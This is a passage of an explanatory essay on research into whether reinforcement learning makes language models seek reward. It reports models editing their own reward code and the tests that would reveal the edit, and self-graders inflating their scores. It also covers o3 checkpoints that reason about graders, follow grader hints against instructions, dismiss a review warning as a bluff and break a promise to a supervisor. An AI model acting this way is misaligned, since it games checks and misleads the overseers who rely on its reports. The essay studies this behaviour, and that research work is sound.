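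Some people took this kind of behaviour as proof that Turner was wrong to say that reward is not the optimisation target. He replied in December 2025 that his claim was about systems that pursue the reward signal for its own sake, whereas nearly all the cheating people had seen was specification gaming. He blames part of the confusion on the term "reward hacking", which a well-known 2016 paper used for both. He also says he had started drafting a post conceding that some of his predictions had failed, before deciding that they had never been about specification gaming.

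Many models now write out their reasoning before answering, and some of it includes remarks such as "to get higher reward, I should do X". These remarks don't settle what a model wants, and Turner lists four things they could mean. The model may be using "reward" loosely for doing well, as a student might say that you need to show your working to get full marks. It may be repeating how AI systems talk in the text it learned from. It may want reward as a means to something else, such as avoiding further training. Or it may want reward for its own sake, which is the only one of the four that his 2022 essay argued against.

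Researchers can separate some of these possibilities by asking narrower questions. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a user tells the model they are one of its graders and then makes a request. A second model reads the first model's reasoning and records separately whether it mentions the grader, whether it gives the grader as a reason to answer, and whether it suspects a test. This distinguishes a passing mention from a reason, but a model that gives the grader as its reason could still be pursuing the grade either as an end or as a means to something else.

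### Models that could set their own reward

Tampering is easier to identify than a motive, because researchers can check whether the model changed the reward. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained a language model at Anthropic on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways. It could earn reward in the early tasks by agreeing with a user's politics, and in a later one by altering a checklist to hide work it hadn't done. They then gave it a task it had never been trained on, in which it could edit the code that supposedly computed its reward.

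The model edited the code to increase its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14 per cent. In 7 of these it also changed the tests that might have revealed the edit. A model that had not been through the series never tampered in 100,000 trials. Turner, who gives the count as 8 in 33,000, says the result matches his prediction, since the model almost never took available reward even after Anthropic had nudged it towards doing so.

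That is a fair reading of the rate, but the model was much weaker than current ones and may often have failed to notice what the code allowed. The 45 cases also show that training on lesser cheating can lead to tampering that nobody rewarded.

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. In one version of the training, each model had direct control of its reward, because it graded its own answer from 0 to 1 and received that grade as the reward. In a second version, it also graded itself, but its reward came from an outside measure of accuracy. In a third, it gave no grade.

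The difference was greatest for summaries. When Llama's own grade was its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. Without self-grading, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting measure inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, inflation was about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and 0.55 when it didn't, so the model was already overconfident and control of the reward added about 0.37. For film reviews, where an answer is plainly right or wrong, inflation was only about 0.20 even when the grade set the reward.

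Africa and Ting also prove that inflation is the best policy for a learner that maximises only this kind of reward. Suppose a top grade always earns 1 and honest work earns at most *r* < 1. Giving the top grade now doesn't reduce later reward, because the top grade remains available on every turn. The learner therefore gains at least 1 − *r* each time it chooses the top grade over honest work. If honest summaries earn 0.20, the gain is 0.80.

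Turner objected to proofs of this kind on the grounds that a learner may never try the action that gets the most reward. The objection has little force here, because these models had to give a grade on every turn and were bound to try some high ones, whereas a person could live a whole life without encountering a wireheading electrode.

This is the closest any of these experiments comes to Olds's rats and their lever, but it doesn't show that the models preferred reward to the task, because a model could write its best summary and still give itself full marks. Once its grade was the whole reward, training no longer rewarded good summaries. Mistral still got about 75 per cent of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades. A model could also learn to write high numbers without learning that they were its reward, much as the chart-reading model could learn a format.

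### Honest answers with suspicious reasoning

On Turner's account, a woman who thinks about how rewarding her pizza will be should come to care more about reward, even though she eats the same slice either way. At Turner's suggestion, Ariana Azarbal and colleagues (2025) tried something similar with a language model in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*.

The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems that each included one incorrect test, such as one that expects 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. A prompt told the model to pass the tests even if this required special rules, because otherwise it would get no reward. The model wrote such rules 28 per cent of the time. The researchers discarded these answers and kept 146 honest ones, many of which they checked by hand. They then trained the model on the honest answers and the reasoning that led to them, but without the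 prompt that had encouraged cheating.

On new problems of the same kind, the model cheated more than it had before training, although every answer it was trained on was honest. When the researchers left the prompt in during training, the model cheated less than it had before training. The increase probably came from the reasoning in the training examples. Half of this reasoning mentioned the tests, and 32 per cent stated an intention to pass them. In one example, the model noticed that the expected minimum was wrong, considered working around it, and decided to write the correct function first. Training on this example reinforces writing the correct function, but also the habit of considering a workaround.

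The effect depends on how often a model already cheats. The same training data made GPT-4o cheat more, but it reduced cheating in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often before training. All three still cheated more than they did after training with the prompt left in. The difference between the models would make sense if the training teaches a model both to think about cheating and to decide against it, because a model that already thinks about cheating all the time would learn only to decide against it.

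Turner takes the result as support for his view that training depends on why a model acted as well as on what it did. A commenter on the post pointed out that the result supports a narrower claim. The reasoning was part of the text that the model learned to reproduce, so it isn't surprising that the model produced more of it. Turner's broader claim is that reward strengthens whatever computation inside the network caused the answer, whether or not the model wrote it down. The researchers could have tested that by training the model on the answers alone. Several readers guessed that this would remove most of the effect.

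Azarbal and colleagues say that this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today, since developers don't normally train this way. They also trained the model on selected examples, not with reinforcement learning. But their result is relevant to how reward-seeking might begin, because a developer could reward only good behaviour, with no mistakes in the scoring, and still strengthen thoughts about passing the tests.

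### Models that reason about their graders

Such thoughts do become more common during ordinary reinforcement learning. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI examined versions of the company's o3 model saved partway through training, before any safety training. They looked for "metagaming", meaning reasoning about grading or oversight that isn't part of the scenario the model has been given. In one test, which asks the model to file safety records with readings over the legal limit, it speculated about whether the scoring system would look for particular keywords in its answer.

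Metagaming increased during this training, in tests of ability and tests of good behaviour. In the safety-records test, the model's reasoning didn't get much longer, so the increase wasn't simply because the model wrote more. In another test, after working out which answers might get the best grade, the model wrote that "we only care about grade for this conversation". Later versions also searched more often for the grader in the files they could access.

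OpenAI then gave o3 safety training before releasing it. The effect varied a great deal from one test to another.

| Test | Metagaming before safety training | Metagaming in the released model | Misbehaviour before | Misbehaviour after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admitting that a coding task is impossible | 62.1% | 58.3% | not given | not given |
| Answering questions when a high score would block the model's release | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
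| Reporting readings over the legal limit | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

The result in the last row may be a success, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or learned to stop writing down its thoughts about the grader. Metagaming was rare in everyday use. They confirmed it in about 0.03 per cent of model turns in a sample of ChatGPT conversations, though the sample came from newer models.

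A model can think about a grader and still ignore it. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a simple test of whether the o3 versions act on such thoughts. The instructions ask for one kind of number, such as an even number, but an attached note indicates that the grader rewards the other kind. A late version from before safety training followed this hint more often than either an early version or the released o3. It sometimes did so even when the instructions said that following the hint would be misaligned, and even when the hint was written in an obscure programming language that the model had to interpret without running it.

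The late version still sometimes followed the hint, even after a warning that people would review its reasoning each time it did. In some of these cases, it reasoned that the warning was a bluff because there would be too much data for anyone to read.

Commenters disagreed about what this shows. One thought that only a model close to wanting reward for its own sake would cheat so openly, because a model with a secret long-term plan would avoid revealing it. A researcher involved in the work replied that "we can't tell what it is". The model had not yet had safety training, so it had little reason to expect bad consequences from cheating openly. It also considered so many theories about the test's purpose that its reasoning could support almost any interpretation.

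A model's actions can also show an interest in scoring. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests.

Written reasoning doesn't include everything a model takes into account. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding about its model Claude Opus 4.8. A monitor that reads the network's internal activity detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in around 5 per cent of a sample of training episodes, though neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning had mentioned one.

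### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore tried to measure reward-seeking from behaviour alone. A model that seeks its grader's approval should behave differently if it comes to believe that the grader favours something else. Telling the model this in a prompt might make it suspect a test, so they trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as company memos and news articles, that described what the grader favours.

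If the documents say that the grader likes a certain style of code, a helpful model might conclude that users like it too. So Højmark and colleagues always described two parties with opposite tastes. They trained one copy of a model to believe that the grader prefers style A and users prefer style B, and another copy to believe the reverse. Their measure of reward-seeking is

gap = logit(*R*₁) − logit(*R*₂)

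where *R*₁ is how often the first copy uses style A, *R*₂ is how often the second copy does, and logit(*p*) is the natural logarithm of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). A positive gap means that the models side with the grader. The logarithm makes it possible to compare styles that are rare to begin with and styles that are already common.

They applied this to four versions of o3 from successive stages of training, all before safety training. The styles were trivial, such as single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the models sided more and more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. Conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less. The trend was clear on average across 14 sets of tasks but weak on some of them.

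In a second, less trivial experiment, the model needed a file-editing tool to finish a programming task, but to get the necessary permissions it had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. One copy learned from the documents that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other copy learned the opposite.

| Version of o3 | Breaks its promise if the grader rewards finishing | Breaks its promise if the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
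|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The gaps in the table follow from the formula. Believing that the grader rewards finishing, rather than honesty, multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and about 68 in the late one. The late version had broken its promise about as often before reading any documents as it did after reading that the grader rewards finishing. So believing that the grader rewards honesty made it break its promise less often, and the documents didn't teach it to lie.

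Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues obtained two models that had learned to pass coding tasks, which were scored only by tests, by editing the tests. The version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that had learned this shifted towards the grader's preferred way of writing lists by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The version of Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, and a narrow habit of editing tests wouldn't change how a model writes lists for its grader, so learning to cheat had apparently also made the models follow the grader's preferences more broadly.

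This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can make a model care about its grader, but the rise during training comes from a single run, on mostly short programming tasks, in versions of o3 that OpenAI never released. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways, though that wouldn't easily explain why the late version reacted so much more than the early one. The method also doesn't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to avoid being changed.

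### What would prove Turner wrong

Turner has said what kind of published result would refute his prediction. Given a clear choice between getting more reward without completing the task and completing the task without more reward, a system would have to choose the reward more than 70 per cent of the time, across a variety of tasks. This behaviour would have to come from ordinary reinforcement learning, not from instructions to maximise reward or examples of doing so. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by altering stored values or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

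No published result appears to meet all three conditions. The model in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* altered its reward code, but far too rarely to qualify. The models that graded themselves influenced the reward signal constantly, but only because the experimenters had made their grades the reward, and they never had to choose between reward and the task. The late version of o3 followed its grader 87 per cent of the time in the promise experiment, which is above Turner's threshold, but it got the reward by finishing the task and broke only its promise to the supervisor. The number test sets reward against the instructions, but a model that follows the hint hasn't interfered with how its reward is calculated.

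The last condition in the 2025 criteria explicitly excludes a model that reliably writes special rules to pass faulty tests. Such a model would seem to count as a reward optimiser by the definition in *Reward is not the optimization target*, because it would give up a correct program for a better score. The exclusion fits the rest of that 2022 essay, which is about agents that value the reward signal itself, but it also makes his prediction harder to disprove. A model could care about little except its scores and never meet the criteria, if it could always get high scores by gaming the tests or doing good work.

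Højmark and colleagues' definition differs in almost the opposite way. A model seeks reward only to the extent that it has some representation of its grader and acts on what it believes the grader wants. It needn't touch the reward signal. By this standard the late version of o3 clearly was a reward-seeker on some tasks, which Turner could accept without giving up his prediction.

He also makes a second prediction, which is harder to refute. To refute it, a result would have to meet the first three conditions. It would also have to hold for a model that had never read about AI, persist after the removal of what the model had learned about badly behaved AI, or come with credible evidence that reinforcement learning alone had caused it. This is meant to rule out a model that chases reward because it has read that intelligent machines do.

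Redwood Research's honest test, which offers a model control of its own training, would come closer to Turner's conditions than any of these experiments. But a model like the late version of o3, which sometimes treated even a plain warning as a bluff, might treat the offer as a bluff too.
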